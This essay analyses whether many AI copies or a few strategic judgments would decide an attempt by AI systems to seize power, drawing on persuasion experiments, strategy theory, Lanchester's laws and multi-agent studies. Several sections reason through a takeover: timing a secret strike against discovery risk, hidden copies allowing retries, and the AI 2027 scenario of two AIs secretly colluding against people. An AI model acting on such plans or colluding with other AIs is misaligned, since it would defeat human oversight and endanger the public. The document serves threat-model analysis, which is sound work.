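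The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that had only seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. In the first runs, Claude concluded that nobody could improve on the known attacks and barely tried. More runs with the same instructions would probably have given up too. A researcher then told Claude that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need prompting, and later refused when it proposed switching to an easier cipher. Claude found the central idea about three days after that work began and eventually produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The researcher wrote only a few short messages, but Claude might not have produced a result without them.

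Checking the two results took very different amounts of work. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so others can see whether it recovers a secret key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, adds that even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

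On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and kept their methods secret, so it is unknown how many copies of the models the researchers used or how much they guided them. But the discovery was a new understanding of weaknesses that had always been there, and once one copy has such an insight, the others can use it.

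An insight like this may not give a lasting lead either, since two companies reached theirs within months of each other. Both are now moving their systems to newer cryptography and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A rival that found the same weaknesses and kept quiet could have used them against these two companies until then, and for longer against anyone slower to change.

### Millions of conversations

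Persuasion is also easy to divide into separate tasks, at least when the aim is to shift public opinion. Each conversation with one person is independent of the others, and the results combine when people vote, buy something or answer a poll.

The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models, and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than short written messages from the same models. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

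Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, largely because the models made more factual claims, though more of those claims were also false. Here too, one good choice improves the work of every copy, because a developer has to work out the training and instructions only once.

Effects are smaller when people already have firm views. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These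 shifts are all self-reported, and a four-point change in attitude doesn't mean that four people in a hundred will vote differently.

Suppose, though, that one conversation in 25 does change a vote. In an electorate of ten million that is split 51 to 49, reversing the result would take just over 100,000 switched votes, or about 2.5 million conversations. At nine minutes each, ten thousand copies could hold those conversations in about 38 hours. A million copies could hold them in less than half an hour, if 2.5 million voters were willing to talk during that time.

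A campaign has the difficulty of getting voters to start a conversation with a chatbot and stay in it, whereas people in experiments have already agreed to take part and are usually paid. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods, but they judged that ordinary campaigns were still much easier to expand.

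At those prices, the 100,000 votes would cost between $5 million and $7 million, which is cheap for a national election. But opponents can buy the same service, and voters who hear from both sides may end up roughly where they started. Each further vote is also likely to cost more, because the cheapest people to reach come first. In Schneier's terms, the limit here is scale, but what's scarce is human attention, which more copies can't supply. A company whose assistant already talks to hundreds of millions of people every week would have much less trouble getting that attention than an outsider.

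### The few whose decision matters

Some plans depend on persuading particular people, such as the official who can cut off a data center's power or the general who commands the troops around a capital. A thousand copies can study the general's past and draft arguments, but they can't each hold a separate conversation with the general. Somebody has to choose one approach, and a bad first attempt may rule out a second.

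Approaching more people can even hurt a plot's chances. Suppose each officer who receives a secret offer has a 20% chance of accepting it and a 10% chance of reporting it. With ten officers, the plotters can expect two recruits, and the chance that nobody reports them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred, they can expect twenty recruits, but the chance that nobody reports them falls below one in 30,000.

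The experiments are weak evidence about such cases because they measured opinions on public questions, mostly among people who risked nothing by changing their minds. An officer who joins a plot may go to prison, and will want to know who else has joined. The small effect of personalization is also limited evidence that knowing more about someone helps less than people fear, because the models had only what participants had written or answered in a survey, and no bribes, threats or long friendship to use. Success with the general probably depends much more on sophistication than on scale.

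### Defenders with the same tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a broader objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The AI 2027 scenario describes an AI takeover within a few years. Buterin argued that it lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Defenders could use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and people could have an assistant on their own devices that warns them of manipulation. Even an assistant less capable than the persuader might help a great deal, because the person would no longer face the persuader alone.

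The software evidence partly supports Buterin. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty partners before any general release, and the makers of Firefox fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing the model. Companies that used a weaker, publicly available Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteer projects have fared much worse. Defenders also have to install each repair on every affected machine, and a published repair helps attackers identify the flaw. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run but warn of a difficult period first. If that period lasted a year, it might be long enough for someone to gain a decisive advantage.

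In the takeover ending of AI 2027, a scenario written by a team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, governments and companies come to trust the leading AI and give it more and more of their work, including military work. The rival power's AI, which should have been a check on it, makes a secret deal with it. By the time the two AIs move against people, they already control the strongest defensive systems. Buterin's defense needs tools that the attacker doesn't control, and people who decide to keep them separate while the leading AI still looks helpful and works better than the alternatives.

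## Why a few judgments may decide the outcome

Buterin's defense depends on an early choice about whether to hand defensive systems to the leading AI. If people did, thousands of AI copies could keep patching software and warning about manipulation, but their work would do little good. An attempt to seize power may likewise depend on a few choices by its planners that determine how useful everyone else's work is.

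### One choice that guides a thousand

A theory of business strategy by Eric Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, explains how this can happen. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013) defines a strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". Van den Steen starts from the complaint that an organization has no strategy, which usually means that each department does something sensible but their actions don't fit together.

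In the model, a project consists of K choices, and a different person makes each one. A choice can be right or wrong in itself, and any two choices can fit together or clash. The project earns

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

Iₖ is 1 if choice k is right in itself and 0 otherwise, and αₖ is the value of being right. Iₖₗ is 1 if choices k and l fit together, and γₖₗ is the value of that fit. Each person learns the right answer to their own choice and what would fit with it, but can't see what the others are choosing. A strategist can investigate a few of the choices and announce them, so that others can fit theirs to them.

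Van den Steen gives the example of a project with 1,000 choices, where being right is worth 1 and fitting with another choice is worth 5. With no strategy, everyone is right in isolation and the project earns 1,000. If the strategist announces one choice, each of the other 999 people gives up 1 to gain 5. The project then earns 1 + 999 × 5 = 4,996, which is the most it can earn. This assumes everyone wants the whole project to succeed. If people care only about their own tasks, the strategist may have to announce six or seven choices, which is still less than 1% of the total.

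However important a choice is, it can't guide other choices unless it interacts with them. An airline can gain or lose a fortune on its fuel contracts, but Van den Steen doesn't count them as strategic because they don't help anyone decide which passengers to pursue. A strategic choice also has to be something people didn't already expect. "Maximize shareholder value" guides nobody, and "gain power" would be just as useless to a million AI copies that already had that goal. A decision to stay away from military computers for a year would guide them much more. The choice also has to last, because nobody will arrange their work around a plan that may change next week.

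Van den Steen argues that the strategic decision is the one that guides other decisions, which may not be the one that is hardest to reverse. One example is the brewer Coors, which around 1985 was deciding whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast. The brewery would be very hard to undo, and it made sense only if Coors meant to sell beer nationwide. The choice between a regional and a national business was therefore the strategic one, because it determined whether to build the brewery. Irreversible steps make a strategy more valuable, since people can't fix a bad fit afterwards, and they also make the choices that guide those steps more strategic.

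For a group trying to take power, an open attack is like the brewery. The group makes its strategic choice earlier, when it decides whether to rely on force, economic growth or an alliance with a government. That choice determines whether it needs to attack at all, and what the copies should do until then.

However, the 1,000-choice example gives less support to the value of good judgment than it seems to, because 4,995 of the 4,996 points come from fit. If the strategist announced a wrong answer and everyone fitted their work to it, the project would lose only one point. Van den Steen finds that even a "strategy bet", a direction chosen with no information about which is best, can be worthwhile when fit matters enough. AI copies could get that benefit by following any rule they all knew.

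The example shows that a few choices can guide many others, but not that those few are hard to make well. Judgment matters more if the value of all the other work depends on the central choice being right, as when geologists choose where an oil company drills.

### An AI in the strategist's chair

In *AI as Strategist* (2025), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, extends Van den Steen's theory to ask what would happen if an AI did the strategist's job. He distinguishes two ways a strategist can help, by making better decisions and by getting people's decisions to fit together. A strategist with formal control can impose a choice, but one without it can only give advice, which people may ignore.

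If the strategist's view is right with probability νₛ, the person responsible is right with probability νₚ, and that person follows the advice with probability ρ, then the chance of a right decision is

ρνₛ + (1 − ρ)νₚ

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 60%. If the manager follows the AI's advice 80% of the time, the decision is right 84% of the time. If the manager follows it only 30% of the time, this falls to 69%. If the AI controlled the decision, it would be right 90% of the time in both cases, so control is worth most to a strategist whom people don't trust.

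Gans assumes that AI will be better where there is plenty of data and that people will be better in new or ambiguous situations. *AI as strategist*, Gans's article for managers, has the AI decide how much stock each of a retailer's stores should hold, while people judge whether the brand suits a new region. Seizing power over the world has no close precedent, so on this view an AI would be bad at the decisions it involves. But Gans concedes that the contrast rests on stereotypes about people and machines. Claude's attack on HAWK also suggests that AI can solve new problems, at least where it can test its ideas.

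The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario may need less persuading than a human manager would. If they all run from the same model, ρ may be close to 1, because each copy is likely to find the same arguments convincing. That would make it easy for them to act together, but it would also make them likely to all follow a bad plan.

### Fourteen hundred fighters, together or apart

Military theory has a simple model of how much one decision about the use of a force can be worth. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Two sides have A and B fighters, and each fighter puts enemies out of action at a steady rate, a for the first side and b for the second:

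dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

During the battle, aA² and bB² both fall at the rate 2abAB, so the difference between them stays constant. If the fighters on both sides are equally good, A² − B² stays the same until one side has nobody left. Lanchester's result is called the square law because a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers.

Suppose 1,400 fighters meet 1,000 equally good ones. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,960,000 − 1,000,000 = 960,000, so the larger side wins with √960,000, or about 980, fighters left. Now suppose its commander sends the 1,400 as two groups of 700, and the 1,000 fight one group at a time. They have √(1,000,000 − 490,000), or about 714, left after the first fight and √(510,000 − 490,000), or about 141, after the second, so they beat the larger army because its commander divided it. To beat all 1,400 at once, each of the 1,000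 would have had to be almost twice as effective.

A planner can also create such a division. Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, the British admiral Nelson wrote a plan for fighting 46 French and Spanish ships with 40 of his own. If the fleets had lined up against each other, the British strength would have been 40² = 1,600, against 46² = 2,116. In Lanchester's reading of the plan, 32 British ships would attack the rear 23 while 8 kept the other 23 busy. The British would then have a slight advantage, with a strength of 32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058.

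However, with just 16 more fighters, the army of 1,400 would have won even if it still arrived in two equal groups, with about 50 fighters left. With 1,600 fighters in two groups of 800, it would have won with about 529 left. Under the square law, dividing an army in half halves its strength, so an army more than √2 (about 1.41) times the size of its enemy can make this mistake and still win. An army that arrives in ten equal groups needs about 3.2 times its enemy's numbers. Enough extra labor can therefore make up for bad judgment here.

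The square law assumes that every fighter can aim at any enemy and switches targets as soon as one falls. It also assumes that nobody retreats, tires or receives help. If the fighters fire blindly into an area, or meet one at a time in hand-to-hand combat, Lanchester's other law applies, and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The 1,400 would then win with 400 left whether they arrived together or in two groups.

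Real battles have given the square law mixed support. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, J. H. Engel (1954) closely reproduced the daily number of American troops on Iwo Jima, but took the loss rates from the same battle. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted those battles particularly well. The law is therefore more useful for understanding why concentration can matter than for predicting who will win. Records of many battles are a better guide to how much troop numbers matter.

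If a few thousand of Karnofsky's copies attacked a month early, they would be in the same position as the first 700. The arithmetic probably doesn't apply to computer attacks, because exploiting one serious flaw can disable thousands of machines at once and one repair can protect them all. But an early attack would still let defenders deal with part of the force before the rest was ready.

### Five decisions and no second try

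Lanchester's commander has one decision to make, but a group seeking power would have several, such as which route to take, whom to trust, what to hide, whom to confront and when to act. Suppose there are five decisions, each is right or wrong independently of the others, and the plan succeeds only if all five are right. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the plan has a 17% chance of success (0.7⁵). If each has a 90% chance, the plan's chance is 59%. Improving only one decision from 70% to 90% raises the plan's chance to 22%, so a specialist who is excellent at timing but ordinary at everything else doesn't help much.

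Labor still matters, because the copies have to carry out the plan. If they succeed 80% of the time, the group with 70% judgment wins 13% of the time. Flawless labor would raise that to 17%, while 90% judgment with the same labor would raise it to 47%.

These numbers depend a great deal on the rule that every decision must be right, first time:

| What the plan allows | Each decision right 70% of the time | Each decision right 90% of the time |
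|---|---|---|
| All five must be right | 17% | 59% |
| One mistake does no harm | 53% | 92% |
| Each decision gets one second try | 62% | 95% |
| All five are right or wrong together | 70% | 90% |

The better judge succeeds three and a half times as often as the worse one when all five decisions must be right the first time, but only about one and a half times as often when each decision gets a second try. The worse judge also gains more from second tries than from becoming as good as the better judge. So the case that a few judgments decide the outcome depends on whether a group seeking power can learn from its mistakes.

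A group that relies on surprise can't test its plan on the people it wants to surprise. Copies of an AI could run millions of simulated attacks, but the simulated governments would react the way the copies already expected governments to react. A failed attempt on a real government would teach the copies more, but that government might then shut down their servers.

In Van den Steen's theory, a competitor is a "strategic rival" if your choices change what it does and its actions change your results. *The Strategy in Competitive Interactions* (Van den Steen, 2018) develops this side of the theory further, defining strategy to include choices that force other choices as well as guide them. A government that can cut off the electricity is a strategic rival to the copies, but a computer program isn't, because it doesn't change when a copy guesses wrongly about where its flaws are. The copies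 can therefore use trial and error on a program, but not safely on a government.

The group also has to judge when to strike, and waiting carries a risk that it can't easily measure. Suppose it would have a 30% chance of winning if it struck today, and each month of preparation adds ten percentage points. Each month also brings a 10% risk that somebody discovers the plan and stops it. The group does best to wait six or seven months, which gives it a 48% chance of winning. If the monthly risk is 20%, it does best to strike after one or two months, with a 32% chance. If it mistakes that 20% risk for 10% and waits six months, its chance drops to 24%. More copies might speed up the preparation, but they can't learn the risk of discovery by trial and error, because being discovered once ends the plan.

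Some routes to power leave much more room for error. A country that tried to outgrow the rest of the world could correct a bad investment the next year, and a company can test a sales pitch on a few customers before using it on millions. The five-decision example fits a coup or surprise attack much better than years of legal growth.

### A virtual Bismarck

Amodei's January 2026 essay lists strategic advice as one of four ways AI could help someone seize or keep power. Amodei calls the AI adviser a "virtual Bismarck". The other three are a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, surveillance that reads the world's electronic communications and picks out people who disagree with the government, and propaganda from AI agents that get to know people over years and shape their opinions.

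Under Otto von Bismarck, the statesman who unified Germany, Prussia fought Denmark, Austria and France one at a time between 1864 and 1871 while the other great powers stayed out. Austria even fought on Prussia's side in the first war. This was close to Lanchester's advice about fighting an enemy's forces separately, but Bismarck did much of the dividing through diplomacy before the fighting began.

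Amodei doesn't estimate how much the adviser would matter compared with the drones, the surveillance or the propaganda. But he expects it to come up with strategies he hasn't thought of and to make better use of all three, so its value would depend partly on how much it had to direct. Even his drone swarm combines labor with judgment, because an AI controls the drones locally and a more powerful one coordinates them across the world.

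The copies would also remove a limit on human rulers. Amodei points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. With enough obedient machines, a handful of people could run an army without anyone else's cooperation, whereas Bismarck had to keep a king on his side. So abundant labor might make a few people's judgment more decisive, because fewer others could block a bad order.

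Amodei thinks defenders could successfully counter drones with drones and propaganda with better education only if their AI were about as powerful as the attacker's. They would then have a virtual Bismarck too, so the attacker's adviser would no longer be an advantage by itself.

### If everyone can copy the winning plan

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) imagines a world in which AIs with goals of their own control 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each able to use the same strategies as effectively as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs do. The humans would keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

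This works only if a group of humans with the same resources as the AIs can match whatever the AIs do, which often seems possible. For example, if the AIs get rich by starting a company, humans can have their own AIs start one and keep the profits. The result then depends on resources, because neither side has a better plan for long.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may not manage to build AIs that pursue human goals. Building a very smart AI would then benefit the AIs but be terrible for everyone else. Some other failures have more to do with strategy. A few AIs that agree on exactly what they want may work together very efficiently, while humans fail to form 99 groups that work together as well. A minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, a threat the majority can't usefully copy.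 In a comment on the post, Wei Dai adds that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. Instead of copying the minority's plan, a majority could also stop the minority from carrying it out.

Copying takes time, however, and it helps only if the side that lost can still act afterward. A bank can copy a rival's successful loan the next year, but a government that has lost its data centers and power stations in a surprise attack can't copy the attack. Its own AI might have thought of the same plan beforehand and prepared for it, but only if that AI was about as good at strategy as the attacker's.

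Judgment still matters under this assumption, but everyone's is about equally good, so resources decide the outcome. In Lanchester's example, the 1,400 win if both commanders know to keep their forces together. Judgment among the leading AI companies may be fairly equal, since two of them found weaknesses in internet cryptography within months of each other. A government whose AI is a year behind theirs could be much worse off.

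### How far ahead anyone can see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that an AI strategist could be much better than good human ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the uncertainty in these forecasts is irreducible. Some of it comes from chance, which more analysis can't remove.

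If this is right, it limits the virtual Bismarck, but a small advantage in each decision can still compound. Suppose trained forecasters make each of the five decisions correctly 70% of the time, and chance limits even the best AI to 75%. The AI's plan then succeeds 24% of the time and theirs 17%, so the AI succeeds about 40% more often. Its real opponents might also be worse than trained forecasters, because many would be tired officials with an hour to decide.

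Planning to win an election also differs from forecasting one, because a planner can change what other people do instead of only guessing it. The planner can pay some people or hide information from others, and can choose a plan that works under several possible outcomes. The planner also knows the plan, which outside forecasters don't. So even if there is a limit to how well public events can be forecast, there may be more room for skill in choosing plans.

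But the same limit helps the case for labor. If the best available plan fails three times in four, a group that can survive a failure and try again has a large advantage over one that can't. With a 24% chance of success per attempt, three independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success. Money, spare servers and hidden copies would matter because they allow another attempt, at least where the first failure doesn't lead to a shutdown.

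In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, the Columbia University political scientist Richard Betts (2000) asks whether strategy works even for people who have armies and years of experience. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and answers ten arguments that such plans can't work. Skeptics argue that war is too complex and uncertain for anyone to steer. Betts describes cases in which strategy can work, but judges the prospects of successfully carrying out any particular strategy to be weak at best. According to the website Classics of Strategy, the historian Hal Brands similarly concluded that grand strategy is extremely difficult but essential to attempt.

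Luck can look like genius afterwards. If a thousand equally skilled commanders each fight five evenly matched battles, about 31 of them will win all five. Historians will probably study those 31 and find reasons for their success. Hernán Cortés, whose small expedition brought down the Aztec Empire, may have been brilliant, lucky or both, and one victory isn't enough to tell which.

*Whence Derives Predictability in Strategy*, a later reply to Betts in Military Strategy Magazine, argues that means, such as troops and equipment, are the best basis for predicting what a strategy can achieve, because they set the physical limits of action. The way a commander uses them helps only to the extent that it is better than the opponent's. On this view, a planner who can't see far ahead should build up resources and rely less on a clever plan. But building up resources takes time, so the planner still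 faces the earlier decision about how long to continue in secret.

Betts's doubts also give a planner with good judgment a reason not to try. If several AIs or groups were each deciding whether to try, and each misjudged its chances by a different amount, the one that most overestimated its chances would probably move first. Christiano lists recklessness as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, since a group that doesn't care whether the world survives can take risks that others won't copy. So the first serious attempt to seize power might well come from a poor strategist, which could still do enormous harm if it had enough copies.

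## Whether more copies can produce better judgment

An AI that is a poor strategist but has many copies could use some of them to improve its strategy. It could have them write many plans and choose the best, or ask each one for its opinion and take the average. It could also try every plan at once instead of choosing.

### Picking one plan out of fifty

Suppose 10% of the plans an AI writes are good. If fifty copies each write a plan independently, there is a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) that at least one is good, but identifying a good plan among the fifty is harder than producing one.

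Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are good, and a judge is right 60% of the time about whether a plan is good. The judge approves 60 good plans and 360 bad ones, so only 14% of the approved plans are good, which is barely better than the 10% chance of picking a good plan at random. If the judge is right 90% of the time, half of the approved plans are good, and at 99%, 92% are. Writing more plans doesn't change any of these percentages. When copies look for software flaws, a tool that detects memory errors can serve as the 99% judge, but there is no such tool for plans to seize power.

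Voting could be an easy way to turn the copies' weak judgment into strong judgment, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 copies vote on each plan and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and about 84% of the approved plans are good. But if they all make the same mistakes, because 40% of the bad plans have a flaw that none of them can see, they all vote the same way, and the approved plans are no better than if one copy had read them.

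Considering more plans can even make the choice worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand is bad but looks better to the judge than any good plan. A set of fifty plans has about a 5% chance of including at least one of these, and a set of five thousand has about a 99% chance. A judge who always picks the plan that looks best will therefore almost certainly pick a bad one from the larger set.

### A million similar opinions

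The same problem limits averaging. Suppose each copy estimates how many days a government would need to shut down the country's data centers. Each estimate has an error with variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two copies have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of N estimates then has an error variance of

r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N

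The formula above comes from squaring the sum of the N errors. The result contains N squared errors, each s² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two copies' errors, each r·s² on average. Dividing by N² gives s²/N + r·s²(N − 1)/N, which rearranges to the formula. As N grows, the formula's second term approaches zero, but its first term stays the same. The first term comes from correlated error, meaning mistakes that many copies make together because they share the same training.

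If a single copy is typically wrong by 10 days, the average is typically wrong by this much:

| Copies (N) | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10 | 3.2 days | 5.3 days | 7.4 days |
| 100 | 1 day | 4.6 days | 7.1 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 days | 4.5 days | 7.1 days |

If the correlation between the copies' errors is r = 0.5, a million copies are only as accurate as two advisers whose errors are unrelated. Ten human advisers with r = 0.2 would be more accurate than the million copies if each human were as good as each copy. If each copy were typically wrong by 7 days instead of 10, the million copies would be slightly more accurate than the ten humans, so improving each copy may help more than adding copies.

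Measuring r for strategic questions is hard because people rarely find out the right answers, but there are signs that it can be high. In the first runs on the weakened AES cipher, Claude wrongly assumed that no better attack was possible. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can tell if a proposed machine learning study is methodologically sound, found a persistent bias toward optimism. If every copy overrates a plan for the same reason, asking more copies makes the group more confident without correcting the error.

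### Every route to the bomb

Sometimes a group can succeed without knowing which plan is best. In 1942, scientists advising the US government on the atomic bomb knew several possible ways to make the material for it: separating the explosive form of uranium with centrifuges, with magnets or by pushing uranium gas through fine barriers, or making plutonium in a reactor. They couldn't tell which would work soonest, so they recommended pursuing all of them.

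The Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges in 1942 and added another method of enriching uranium in 1944. Engineers struggled for years with the barriers needed for gaseous diffusion, and the project might have finished much later if it had relied on that method alone. By 1945, the uranium plants were working in sequence, each enriching what the previous one had produced, and the reactors were making plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The project cost about $2 billion, most of it for the plants that made these materials.

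Here money and labor replaced judgment about which technology would work, though the leaders still had to decide that the bomb was worth the cost. If four routes each have a 40% chance of working, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is 87%. An adviser who could pick out a route with a 60% chance would be less useful than the money to try all four.

This worked because a failed plant didn't stop the others or warn the enemy. On many routes to power, one attempt can rule out another or warn the enemy. A group can't form an alliance with a government and attack it at the same time, and one failed coup puts the guards on alert against the next. A million copies could make many more attempts at designing a weapon or starting a company, but they might still get only one attempt at a coup.

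AI systems can already try several plans at once on harmless tasks. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three teams of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o worked separately on each of 165 research questions, such as how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009. When the system accepted the first answer, it finished 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one team and got about as many answers right. When it waited for all three teams and had a model weigh their answers, it solved about nine more questions than one team did, at roughly three times the cost. With five teams, it solved about eleven more than one team did.

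Zhang and colleagues also told the system to make each plan different from the ones before, which should have made the teams' mistakes less alike. This did no better than asking for a plan several times. They suspect that the system added unnecessary steps just to make the plans different.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The broadest test of how agents work together comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave six sets of tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in five arrangements:

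- A single agent did everything.
- Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent handed out the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debated as equals.
- A hybrid team had a lead agent, but its workers could also message one another.

Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A single agent could therefore reason for longer than any member of a team.

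The results varied enormously between tasks. This table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower the best and worst team arrangements scored relative to that:

| Task set | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
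| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft world | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average includes both the 80.8% gain and the 70% loss. The financial tasks divided well because one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings and a third could study its operations, while the lead agent combined their findings.

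The planning tasks were mostly short series of steps, each depending on the one before. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the right places and crafts the wall. The centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third do the work. The messages between them used tokens that a single agent could have used for thinking.

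Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused, based on the agents' logs. The failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

They then fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given system would do. On combinations not used to fit it, the model explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373), or 41% with a better measure of each AI model's ability. A much simpler version, which used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full model picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 20% for guessing. But it didn't predict success rates well on a new task set,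 so we can't use it to predict how well a team would plan a coup.

Kim and colleagues consider their most robust result to be that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their strictest statistical check, a single agent's success still predicted success in general, but the evidence that it changes the value of adding agents was weaker. However, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of the 16 cases from the two task sets added later.

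Mixing different models in a team should reduce correlated errors because the models make different mistakes, but a weaker model also makes more mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried thirteen mixtures on the web research tasks. Mixed teams with a lead agent did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member.

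These results come from agents that share a fixed budget. An AI seizing power with a million copies would have a million copies' worth of computing, so it would not have to give each one less time to think. It could have one copy write the plan while the rest earned money. The 70% loss therefore shows only that dividing a plan badly makes an AI worse at planning, not that having more copies does.

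### Stronger models in 2026

The most capable models in the main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues later tested their predictions for teams of newer models on the web research tasks, and were off by about six percentage points on average. This result is encouraging but covers only one type of task. If the 45% rule holds, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, because one agent will more often be enough. But people will also give better models harder tasks, where teams may help again.

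Teams still do well on work that can be divided. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner hands parts of a task to as many as five workers, each with its own desktop computer. The system completed 46.4% of 233 tasks, such as sorting a folder of documents or comparing prices between shops. The best single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 12.9 percentage points lower and used about twice as many steps. The two systems ran different models, so teamwork may not explain the whole difference. How much work could run in parallel depended mainly on whether the steps relied on one another, and less on the type of application.

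Poor organization accounts for some of the inefficiency of teamwork. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *SquidAgent* that parallel agents often take longer than one agent would, because each worker has to rediscover what the lead agent already knew and someone has to fix the inconsistencies in their outputs. If four parts of a job take ten minutes each, one agent needs 40 minutes. Four agents need ten minutes plus the time for this extra work, so dividing the job saves time only if the extra work adds less than 30 minutes.

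Lin and colleagues reduced both problems. Each worker continues the lead agent's session, so it starts with the lead agent's knowledge and earlier decisions. The lead agent also writes down shared conventions before dividing the work. On nine tasks, their system was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Like the choices that Van den Steen's strategist announces, the shared conventions let each worker fit its part to the others. But every worker also inherits any bad decision the lead agent has already made.

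### Thinking longer or trying more often

An AI can use spare computing power to run more copies of itself or to let one copy think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on questions that require combining several facts. In tests of models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team given the same number of thinking tokens. Teams caught up only when the single agent had trouble using all the information in its context. In many earlier reports, teams may have done better simply because they did more thinking in total.

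*PACE* (2026) collected results from many such experiments. Teams beat a single agent's first answer in 37% of 358 comparisons. They won only 24% of 360 comparisons against repeated sampling, in which one model answers the same question several times and the system combines the answers, for instance by taking the most common one. Half of the comparisons with a single answer came from one study, but teams still trailed repeated sampling on average when that study was excluded. *PACE* also recommends giving the single agent any answer-checking tool the team has, because otherwise the tool's benefit can be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork.

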